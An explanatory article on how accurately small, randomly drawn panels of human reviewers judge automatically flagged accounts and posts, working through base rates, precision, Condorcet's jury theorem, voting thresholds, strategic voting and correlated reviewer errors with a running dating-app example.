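# How accurately small, randomly drawn panels of human reviewers judge activity flagged by AI

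## How a flagged case reaches a panel, and how its accuracy is counted

Online platforms, multiplayer games and chatbot services carry far more activity than people could read, so software screens posts, accounts, matches or conversations and flags anything that may break a rule. Someone then has to decide whether the flag is right and either uphold it, in which case the service acts, or dismiss it, in which case nothing happens.

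One way to decide a flagged case is to draw a few reviewers at random from a large pool, have each vote separately, and act only if enough of them vote to uphold the flag. These panels normally have between three and about a dozen members. A panel's accuracy depends partly on how good the reviewers are and how many votes the rule requires. It also depends heavily on what share of the flags were right to begin with, which can be tiny for rare violations.

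### From screening to action

Tinder's *Case Reviews* describes a typical process for handling suspected rule-breaking on the dating app. Detection tools or user reports flag an account. Software decides some cases and applies the penalty automatically. Staff review the accounts in the remaining cases and decide whether a violation occurred. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a similar process for Facebook and Instagram, and in it Meta acknowledges that it sometimes marks harmless posts for removal.

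A panel replaces the single staff member. Suppose an account on a dating app sends the same message, with the same link, to sixty strangers in an hour. The screening system flags it as likely spam, but the account may belong to a scammer or to someone inviting all her matches to a singles evening. Software then draws five people from a pool of 1,000 eligible reviewers and shows each of them the messages and the account's history. Each reviewer votes without seeing the other votes. If the voting threshold is 4 of 5, the service suspends the account only if at least four reviewers vote to uphold the flag. Some services might escalate a 3–2 split to an expert.

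The designers of a panel choose how many votes are needed to decide a case. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), a proposal for settling disputes about whether online content is accurate, uses a simple majority of an odd-numbered jury drawn from a much larger pool, so votes cannot tie. It also allows an even-numbered jury, in which case a tie leaves the dispute open and both sides get their deposits back. Requiring more than a simple majority protects innocent users better but lets more violators go.

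### The basic measures

A hypothetical system screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are violators. It flags 90% of the violators and 1% of the innocent accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real violators | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come straight out of this table:

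- Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the system recognises: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of innocent items that it recognises as innocent: 989,901 of 999,900, or 99%.
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are real violations: 100 in a million, or 0.01%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: 90 of 10,089, or 0.89%.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, so they need not change when violators become rarer. Precision does change, because it uses counts from both rows.

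The same measures apply to a reviewer or a panel, with "uphold" in place of "flag". The panel sees only the 10,089 flagged accounts, not the full million, so its base rate is the system's precision. About one case in 112 is a real violator, so nearly all of the panel's work is recognising innocent people.

A panel's voting threshold, written k of n, means that k of its n reviewers must vote to uphold. Error correlation measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more often two reviewers are wrong on the same item than they would be if their errors were independent. If two reviewers are each wrong on 10% of items, at correlation 0 they are both wrong on 1% of items. At correlation 1 they are wrong on the same 10%, so adding the second reviewer doesn't improve accuracy.

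Plain "accuracy", the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when violations are rare. The system in the table classifies 99.0% of accounts correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% correctly.

The same mistakes can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. The 9,999 wrong flags are 1% of all accounts and 99% of all flags. Meta has published figures of both kinds. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so eight or nine in every hundred removals were wrong. Precision is the relevant figure for someone whose post has just been removed. Raw counts also matter. The Oversight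 Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, noted that at about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, 99% accuracy would still leave a million daily mistakes.

### Why almost all the flags are wrong

When the base rate is low enough, meaning very few accounts are violators, fewer than 1% of a system's flags can be correct even if it catches 90% of violators and clears 99% of innocent accounts. If violators were more common, a larger share of the same system's flags would be correct.

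| Violators per million | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes between rows, because almost everyone is innocent in every row. Better detection would not raise precision much either. If the system caught all 100 violators, it would still produce 9,999 wrong flags, and precision would still be under 1%.

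The general formula is Bayes' rule. With sensitivity s, base rate b, and f for the share of innocent items wrongly flagged (one minus specificity):

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The mathematician Marco Pollanen has applied this to screening in two papers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyses a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% probability of matching any given indicator, and so matches five on average by chance. The probability of matching at least 15 is about 0.0226%, which gives about 226 wrong flags in a city of a million innocent people. This probability is far higher than the 3 in 10^35 or so for matching 15 indicators named in advance, because the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000. If the city also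 has 100 real violators and the system catches 90 of them, only a little over a quarter of the flags are correct, even though the specificity is 99.98%.

Pollanen's argument is mathematical and includes no test on operational surveillance data, which agencies and companies mostly keep private. Its simplifications seem to favour the screening system. The basic model treats the indicators as independent, but positive correlation between them makes wrong flags more common.

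A search can produce strong evidence even when the base rate is low. Pollanen contrasts the city with a DNA database, where the probability of a chance match is about one in a trillion. Searching a million profiles then produces about 0.000001 wrong matches on average, so a hit is still strong evidence. The strength of a flag as evidence depends on how the expected number of right flags compares with the expected number of wrong ones.

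*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) expresses how good a flag must be as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of flagging a real case divided by the probability of flagging an innocent one. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for flags to be right half the time. At the running example's base rate of 0.01%, it must be at least 9,999, but the system's ratio is only 90. The same requirement applies to any classifier, including a human panel. Only 0.89% of the flags that reach the panel are right, so the panel must be about 111 times as likely to uphold a right flag as a wrong one for half of the upheld flags to be right. A single reviewer who upholds 90% of right flags and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 9.

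One in 10,000 is a realistic base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It compared detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Some violations are more common. Meta put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%.

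*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working computer security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Alerts in that last group are hard to count as simply right or wrong, because the detection rule worked as written but there was nothing to punish.

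Meta's precision of about 91% is for removals, some of which come after human review, while the 0.89% in the running example is for raw flags, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Meta's figure also pools very different kinds of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter and on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, and that it would be inappropriate to apply the precision for spam to violence. Overall precision can therefore be high even if precision on a rare violation is poor.

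The usual remedy for machine errors is to have a person check the results. European law requires a person to check every automated match in airline passenger data before the police or border guards receive it. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 500,000 wrong matches a year in the EU. Wernick and colleagues found no information on how accurate the human check is, so their study had to rely heavily on the assumption that it never lets a wrong match through.

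### What a random draw does

A random draw prevents the accused user from choosing friends as reviewers, or a complainant from choosing allies. It also makes packing a panel hard, at least when the pool is large. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reviewers in the dating-app example conspire to get innocent rivals suspended. At a threshold of 4 of 5, they need at least four seats on the same panel, and the chance of that is about 1 in 37,000 per case. Protecting a guilty friend is much easier, since two votes to dismiss block a suspension, and the conspirators get two or more seats in about 1 in 45 cases. The draw's safety also depends on controlling who enters the pool. If the conspirators can register enough accounts to make up 300 of the 1,000, their chance of getting at least four seats rises to about 3%.

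Selecting reviewers at random does not make them more accurate. If reviewers in the pool uphold one wrong flag in five on average, so will the reviewers drawn from it. Random selection also does not make their errors independent, because people who have read the same guidelines and are looking at the same misleading screenshot can all make the same mistake.

Users seem to notice the competence problem. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) compared juries of users with expert panels, paid contractors and algorithms. Participants strongly preferred the experts, although the researchers had expected them to favor juries for their democratic appeal. One participant objected that jurors "could be just about anybody", and a quarter valued the experts' training. These are opinions about legitimacy and do not measure how often either group is right.

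### Scoring a panel when nobody knows the truth

The running example assumes exactly 100 violators, but a real service has no list of its violators. Missed violations are especially hard to count, and Wernick and colleagues left them out of their study because one can determine them only in a controlled evaluation where the truth is known. A service could in principle sample its unflagged accounts, but in the running example a reviewer would have to look through about 99,000 of them to find one missed violator.

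Researchers therefore usually score a panel against a reference verdict, most often the judgement of experts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications on the quality of human labelling and interviews with ten researchers, describes such "gold labels" as stand-ins for a truth that may be unknown or contested. Sometimes the reference verdict itself comes from a small panel. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company may have two people label a sampled item and a third break ties, because its labellers make mistakes.

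Even a perfect panel will score below 100% if the reference labels it is scored against contain errors. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If two experts are equally good and err independently, that much agreement implies that each is right about 82–87% of the time. A perfect panel scored against one of them would therefore appear wrong in at least one case in eight. Reference labels can also shift over time. Meta reported an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributed it to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the samples.

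Agreement among reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no reference, but Harvey and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat the two as the same. Reviewers can agree because they all misread the rule in the same way or share a false assumption. Several of the researchers Harvey's team interviewed knew this and still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect it. Low agreement may come from careless reviewers, an unclear rule, or a case file that lacks the information needed to decide, and replacing the reviewers fixes only the carelessness.

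The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, made the same distinction in an old draft guidance document. It told manufacturers that if they had compared a test only with an existing test, and never with patients' true condition, they could report agreement but should make no claims about sensitivity or specificity.

In the running example, reviewers who dismissed every flag without reading it would agree with each other on all 10,089 cases. They would also be right on 99.1% of them, because that share of the flags is wrong. But their sensitivity would be zero, because they would dismiss the flags on all 90 violators the system caught.

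## Theory: panels whose reviewers err independently

If reviewers are right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, a panel that decides by majority will be right more often than a single reviewer. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785. But when most of the flags are wrong, a panel can judge the great majority of cases correctly even though most of the people it punishes are innocent.

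### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. It has two assumptions:

- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
- Competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

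Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Adding two reviewers to an odd-sized panel can change its decision only if the existing members are split by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. The change may correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one. If each reviewer is right with probability p, the ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p, or four to one when reviewers are right 80% of the time.

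The competence assumption mostly holds when panels are drawn at random, even though real reviewers differ in skill. Suppose half of a large pool is right 90% of the time and the other half 70%. Each vote on a randomly drawn panel then has an 80% chance of being correct, and across many cases the panels are exactly as accurate as if every reviewer were right 80% of the time. Random selection does not make reviewers' errors independent, but the calculations below assume that they are.

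### The k-of-n formula

Let p be the probability that one reviewer votes to uphold a given flag. The probability that j particular reviewers uphold it and the other n − j dismiss it is p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) ways to choose which j reviewers those are. Adding up every outcome with at least k votes to uphold gives:

P(panel upholds) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

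A service has to run this formula twice. For right flags, p is the reviewers' sensitivity, s. For wrong flags, it is f, the share of wrong flags that a single reviewer upholds.

If reviewers are right 80% of the time on both kinds of flag, then s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. A 2-of-3 panel upholds a right flag with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896 and a wrong one with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so it is right 89.6% of the time on both kinds. Majority accuracy is 80% for one reviewer, 89.6% for three, 94.2% for five and 96.7% for seven.

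Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same formula to study committees that accept or reject projects. They showed that adding members without raising the number of votes needed to accept makes a committee accept more projects, both good and bad. For example, requiring 2 votes out of 5 instead of 2 out of 3 raises the share of wrong flags that the 80% reviewers uphold from 10% to 26%.

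### Reviewers who are worse than chance on one kind of item

Suppose that reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags but also 60% of wrong ones. If half of all flags were correct, each reviewer would be right 65% of the time, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition that reviewers be right more than half the time. But larger panels deciding by majority vote would uphold more of the flags against innocent users. One reviewer upholds 60% of wrong flags, a panel of three upholds 65%, a panel of five 68% and a panel of seven 71%.

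The reviewers' votes are not independent across all cases here, because whether a flag is right affects every reviewer's chance of being correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem that requires independence only within each kind of case, but also requires reviewers to be right more than half the time on each kind. The suspicious reviewers do not meet the second requirement.

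Suspicious reviewers can still be useful if the panel uses a different threshold. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that for a large group to reduce both kinds of error, the required share of votes must lie between f and s, which is between 60% and 90% for these reviewers. A 4-of-5 panel of them upholds 92% of right flags and 34% of wrong ones, compared with 90% and 60% for a single reviewer.

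Panels of reviewers who are reluctant to uphold flags need a low voting threshold. If each reviewer upholds 40% of correct flags and 5% of wrong ones, a majority vote of five upholds only 32% of correct flags, fewer than a single reviewer would. If two of the five votes are enough, the panel upholds 66% of correct flags and 2.3% of wrong ones.

So to choose a sensible threshold, a service needs to know how accurately its reviewers judge correct flags and wrong flags separately, not just their overall accuracy.

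### Three thresholds in the running example

In the running example, the panel receives 10,089 flags, of which 90 are right and 9,999 are wrong. If each reviewer judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Real violators suspended | Innocent users suspended | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 81 | 1,040 | 7.2% |
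| 3 of 5 | 85 | 579 | 13% |
| 4 of 5 | 66 | 67 | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 29 | 3 | 90% |

The 2-of-3 panel decides 89.6% of cases correctly and catches most violators, but about 13 of every 14 people it suspends are innocent.

Requiring 4 of 5 reviewers to agree, rather than 2 of 3, lets 14 more violators go and spares 973 more innocent users, or about 68 for each extra violator missed. Few services would turn that down, although the 4-of-5 panel catches fewer violators than one reviewer would. Going from 4 of 5 to 5 of 5 lets another 37 violators go and spares only 64 more innocent users, fewer than two for each violator. The unanimous panel's suspensions are nearly all correct, but it misses two thirds of the violators that the screening system found.

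Requiring a smaller panel to be unanimous is a poor substitute for requiring 4 of 5 votes. A 3-of-3 rule suspends fewer violators (46) and more innocent users (80) than a 4-of-5 rule.

### The best threshold

Each vote multiplies the odds that the flag is right by a likelihood ratio: s/f for a vote to uphold and (1 − s)/(1 − f) for a vote to dismiss. For the 80% reviewers, these ratios are 4 and 1/4, so opposite votes cancel and the combined factor depends only on the margin. A 4–1 vote to uphold has a margin of three, so it multiplies the odds by 4³ = 64.

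The odds that the flag is right start at 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. A 4–1 vote in its favor raises them to 64 to 111, so the flag is still more likely wrong than right.

Whether to uphold it then depends on how bad the two errors are. Upholding does less expected harm than dismissing if

(odds that the flag is right) × (harm of a missed violation ÷ harm of a wrong penalty) > 1

For a panel of five, this gives:

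| Votes to uphold–dismiss | Chance that the flag is right | Uphold if missing a violator is at least this many times as bad as suspending an innocent user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 4–1 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 3–2 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 2–3 | 0.2% | 444 |

A service that considers the two errors equally bad should therefore require 5 of 5 votes. The 4-of-5 rule's overall precision of 50% is misleading here because it combines unanimous decisions, which are usually right, with 4–1 decisions, which are usually wrong. The 4-of-5 rule makes about 91 errors, slightly more than the 90 that would result from dismissing every flag unread, while the 5-of-5 rule makes 64.

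A service might instead consider a missed violator ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension, perhaps because the violators are dangerous and an innocent user can appeal. Then 4 of 5 is the best rule. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a missed violator, even a unanimous panel of five provides too little evidence, so the service should dismiss the flag or ask more people.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) proves that the best rule for combining votes weights each one by the logarithm of that reviewer's odds of being right, sums them, and adds one term for the prior odds and one for the relative stakes. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one right 60% of the time gets 0.41. To use these weights, a service needs a reliable track record for each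 reviewer. If all reviewers are equally skilled, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to a k-of-n threshold.

Another of their results covers cases where the panel is not worth consulting. With equal harms, the prior odds in the running example contribute −4.71 to the sum. Three unanimous votes from reviewers who are 80% accurate contribute only +4.16, so no vote by a panel of three could justify a suspension.

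Nitzan and Paroush assumed that each expert is equally good at recognising both kinds of case. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, allowed the two error rates to differ. In the notation used here, the best k is the smallest whole number that is at least

K = [ln β + n · ln((1 − f)/(1 − s))] / ln[s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s))]

where β is the odds against the flag multiplied by the harm of a wrong penalty and divided by the harm of a missed violation. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, later generalised several of the earlier results.

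With equal harms and the 80% reviewers, Sah's formula simplifies to K = n/2 + 1.7, so the best rules are 5 of 5, 6 of 7, 7 of 9 and 8 of 11. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's finding that when the two error rates are equal, the best threshold rises by about half a vote for each added member, and so gets closer to a simple majority as a share of the panel. For a panel of three, the formula gives 3.2, which rounds up to 4 votes, one more than the panel has. Sah considers thresholds only up to n, and so would use 3 of 3. That rule produces 124 errors, more than dismissing everything would.

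A panel of weaker reviewers can be little help when violations are rare. Each vote to uphold from the suspicious reviewers described earlier multiplies the odds that a flag is right by only 1.5. Five such votes multiply the odds by 7.6, so a flag that started at odds of 1 to 111 still has only about a 6% chance of being right.

Marshall and colleagues recommend thresholds below a majority for rare events, the apparent opposite of the advice here, because they assume different reviewers. Each reviewer in their model already allows for the rarity and votes to uphold a flag only on strong evidence, so even one vote to uphold is strong evidence. The reviewers in the running example judge each case as if right and wrong flags were equally common, so the threshold has to correct for the rarity of right flags. In a standard signal-detection model like theirs, reviewers just as discerning as the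 80% ones but far stricter might uphold 26% of right flags and 1% of wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best rule for five of these stricter reviewers is 2 of 5, which suspends about 35 violators and 10 innocent users. It makes about 65 errors in total, one more than the 5-of-5 rule makes with the original reviewers.

If a service tells its panel reviewers that 99% of flags are wrong and they become stricter, a threshold that suited them before will probably be too high.

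### Whether unanimity backfires

So far every reviewer has voted for what they think is true. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that jurors under a unanimity rule have a reason to vote against their own view. A juror's vote matters only if it changes the verdict, and under unanimity that happens only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence should therefore vote as if everyone else had voted to convict. So many votes for guilt would outweigh one private doubt, so the juror votes to convict as well.

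If all the jurors reason this way, though, their votes carry less information, because those who lean towards innocence sometimes vote to convict. In one example, five jurors each read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and both errors are equally bad. In equilibrium, a juror who leans towards innocence votes to convict 56% of the time, and the jury convicts 11% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. Under simple majority, where the same jurors have no reason to vote against their own judgement, both error rates are 5.8%.

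When conviction requires a unanimous vote, larger juries convict a larger share of innocent defendants. The share is 7.9% with three jurors, 11% with five and 14% with twelve. If the jurors voted honestly, the share with five would be 0.03%.

Peter Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* by adding mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. He found conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity does protect the innocent. Neither addition fits the panels described here very well, because their members vote separately and a failed vote dismisses the flag.

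The low base rate matters more. In the running example, a reviewer on a 5-of-5 panel who thinks a flag is wrong has the deciding vote only if the other four voted to uphold it. Those four votes and the reviewer's own doubt together multiply the odds that the flag is right by 64, but the odds started at 1 to 111, so the flag is still probably wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, voting to dismiss remains the right choice. Under 4 of 5, a reviewer who thinks the flag is right has the deciding vote only when the others split 3–1 in favor of upholding it, and a flag with four votes out of five is right only 37% of the time. A strategic reviewer would therefore vote to dismiss it despite thinking it is right, and more violators would go free.

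In both cases, a reviewer does best by voting honestly if the others do too and the threshold is the best one given that reviewer's view of the odds and harms. The 50–50 jury had trouble because unanimity was far stricter than its members' own standard of proof.

Laboratory subjects behave strategically to some extent. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), had groups of three or six people decide by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority, contrary to the theory's prediction.

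Reviewers on a flagging panel might also vote strategically, even if they don't know the other members, because the argument assumes only that a juror knows how many votes the rule requires. Not knowing the odds may not do much to prevent this either. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, ran a voting experiment without telling subjects how reliable their information was, and the results suggest that people can still vote strategically.

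Hiding the threshold should work better, since a reviewer who doesn't know it can't tell when their vote would be decisive. This follows from the theory, but neither experiment tested it, because both compared behaviour under known rules. Reviewers might also guess the threshold, or infer it if they learn what happened to the cases they judged. Even so, strategic voting looks like a weak objection to unanimous panels. A much stronger objection is that a 5-of-5 rule releases 61 violators in the running example even when everyone votes honestly.

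### Comparing the formula with real readers

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues tested panels of radiologists on 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. They had 16,813 readings of these mammograms by 101 radiologists, and formed panels by drawing radiologists at random and combining their separate judgements. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without it for further tests.

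The researchers tuned the voting threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. With five readers, they could either raise sensitivity to 86.1% while keeping false alarms close to the single-reader rate, or cut false alarms to 22.6% while keeping sensitivity about the same.

These gains are smaller than the independent formula predicts. Five independent readers with the same average rates, deciding by simple majority, would recall 91% of the women with cancer and 21% of those without it. They would achieve both improvements at once, and each would be slightly larger than the actual panels' best. The actual panels could also improve on both measures at once, but by less. To reach 86.1% sensitivity, they had to give up nearly all of the reduction in false alarms, and vice versa. One would expect this if many radiologists misread some of the same mammograms.

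## Theory: panels whose reviewers make the same mistakes

When reviewers tend to be wrong about the same cases, a panel corrects fewer of their errors than the formula for independent errors predicts, and adding reviewers may not help much. The shortfall is largest under strict thresholds. In the running example, a 5-of-5 rule suspends 3 innocent users if errors are independent and about 109 if they are moderately correlated.

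### Why secret votes still go wrong together

Separate, secret voting stops reviewers from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anything affecting several voters at once will correlate their votes. Its examples are shared evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists cannot communicate, but they all read the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. Most of them will get the answer wrong, and asking another fifty would not change that.

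Reviewers of flagged accounts are in a similar position. For the dating-app user who invites sixty matches to a singles evening, all five reviewers have read the same guidelines and see the same messages, but none sees her booking with the venue. Prejudice can have the same effect. If much of the pool distrusts people who write in broken English, most panels drawn from it will contain several reviewers who do.

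Shared evidence limits the accuracy of even a very large panel. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) models votes that depend on the truth only through the evidence that all the jurors see. When that evidence is misleading, adding jurors who read it competently makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### Defining error correlation

If each reviewer is wrong on a share e of cases, the error correlation between two of them, written ρ, is

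ρ = (share of cases on which both are wrong − e²) / (e · (1 − e))

If two reviewers are each wrong on 20% of cases, ρ = 0.2 means that both are wrong on 7.2% of cases, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. When the first reviewer is wrong, the second is also wrong 36% of the time instead of 20%.

A service should calculate ρ separately for right flags and wrong flags, because combining them can make reviewers' errors look correlated. The suspicious reviewers described earlier do much worse on wrong flags than on right ones. Even if their errors were independent within each kind of flag, they would show a correlation of 0.27 across an even mix of the two.

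For a panel drawn at random from a large pool, ρ has a simple interpretation. Each case has some probability q that a randomly chosen reviewer will judge it correctly. This might be 99% for an obvious scam and 30% for the singles evening. Once the case is fixed, the draws are independent, so one reviewer's mistake tells you nothing further about the next reviewer. Errors are correlated across cases only because q varies, and ρ measures how much:

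ρ = variance of q / (p · (1 − p))

where p is the average of q, or a reviewer's overall accuracy on that kind of flag.

A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be negative for these panels either. Negative correlation would improve their majority decisions, as Arrhenius and Markström (2024) point out in *More, better or different?*, because one member would tend to be right where another is wrong. They ask whether choosing jurors with different moral outlooks could produce negative correlation, or at least reduce positive correlation. A service that tried this would have to compose its panels deliberately, for instance by reserving seats for different groups of reviewers, instead of using a simple random draw.

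### The effective number of reviewers

Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρ · p(1 − p). A panel of n has n scores and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

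m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, a panel of five has the same variance as 2.8 independent reviewers, and a panel of eleven has the same variance as 3.7. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so no panel at this correlation can match more than 5 independent reviewers. The limit is 10 at ρ = 0.1 and 2.5 at ρ = 0.4.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. Two panels whose vote shares have the same average and variance can reach a correct majority at different rates, because that rate depends on the whole distribution of q. The accuracy of m independent reviewers can therefore be higher or lower than the panel's actual accuracy.

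### A worked model

The beta-binomial model is a convenient way to let q vary. It assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average of q is a/(a + b), and the correlation ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a = 3.2 and b = 0.8 gives an average accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.2. Reviewers are then right more than 90% of the time on 38% of cases, and wrong more often than right on 8%.

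An urn can simulate the votes. It starts with 16 white balls for correct votes and 4 black balls for wrong ones. Each vote is a ball drawn from the urn, which then goes back in with five more of the same colour. The first vote has a 4/20 (20%) chance of being wrong. If every earlier vote was wrong, the chance rises to 9/25 (36%) for the second vote, 14/30 (47%) for the third, 19/35 (54%) for the fourth and 24/40 (60%) for the fifth.

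Multiplying the first three probabilities gives a 3.4% chance that all three members of a panel are wrong. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 11.5%, so the majority is right 85.1% of the time. The same method gives the accuracy of panels of other sizes.

| Reviewers | Majority accuracy if independent | Majority accuracy at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
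| 3 | 89.6% | 85.1% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 3.5 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.5% | 3.7 |
| No limit | 100% | 92.0% | 5 |

A panel of five reviewers whose errors are correlated is less accurate than a panel of three whose errors are independent. Going from five reviewers to eleven more than doubles the work and raises accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

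The ceiling is 92.0% because reviewers are more often wrong than right on 8% of cases. A very large panel gets almost all of those cases wrong and almost all of the others right. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority accuracy approaches the share of cases on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half of any cases on which they are exactly 50–50, as the group grows. The 92.0% ceiling is lower than the 94.2% that five independent reviewers reach, even though the effective number approaches five.

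*Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the Reliability of Majority Voting* (Berg, 1996) uses a related urn model to represent contagion, where each vote makes the next voter more likely to vote the same way. Reviewers who influence each other can therefore produce the same voting records as reviewers who never communicate but face the same hard cases. A service that finds ρ = 0.2 in its data can't tell from that value whether it needs to stop its reviewers talking or give them better evidence.

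### What correlation does to strict thresholds

The next table shows the same model's results for the running example, with 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.2 on both right and wrong flags. It repeats the independent-reviewer results for comparison.

| Rule | Violators suspended, independent | Violators suspended, ρ = 0.2 | Innocent users suspended, independent | Innocent users suspended, ρ = 0.2 | Precision at ρ = 0.2 |
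| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 81 | 77 | 1,040 | 1,488 | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 85 | 78 | 579 | 1,281 | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 66 | 65 | 67 | 474 | 12% |
| 5 of 5 | 29 | 42 | 3 | 109 | 28% |

Correlation roughly doubles the number of innocent users that a panel of five suspends by simple majority. It multiplies the number by seven if suspension requires four votes, and by 34 if it requires all five. A strict threshold protects innocent users because so many independent reviewers are unlikely to all make the same mistake. The chance that five independent reviewers all do so is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. In the urn, where each mistake makes the next more likely, the chance is 20% × 36% × 47% × 54% × 60%, or 1.1%.

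Correlation also makes unanimous correct votes more common, so the 5-of-5 rule catches 42 violators instead of 29. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives a similar example with three jurors who are each right 75% of the time. In one of its solutions, a correlation of 0.2 raises the chance that all three are right from 42% to 51%, and the chance that all three are wrong from 1.6% to 4.4%. When nearly all the flags are wrong, the increase in unanimous errors matters far more.

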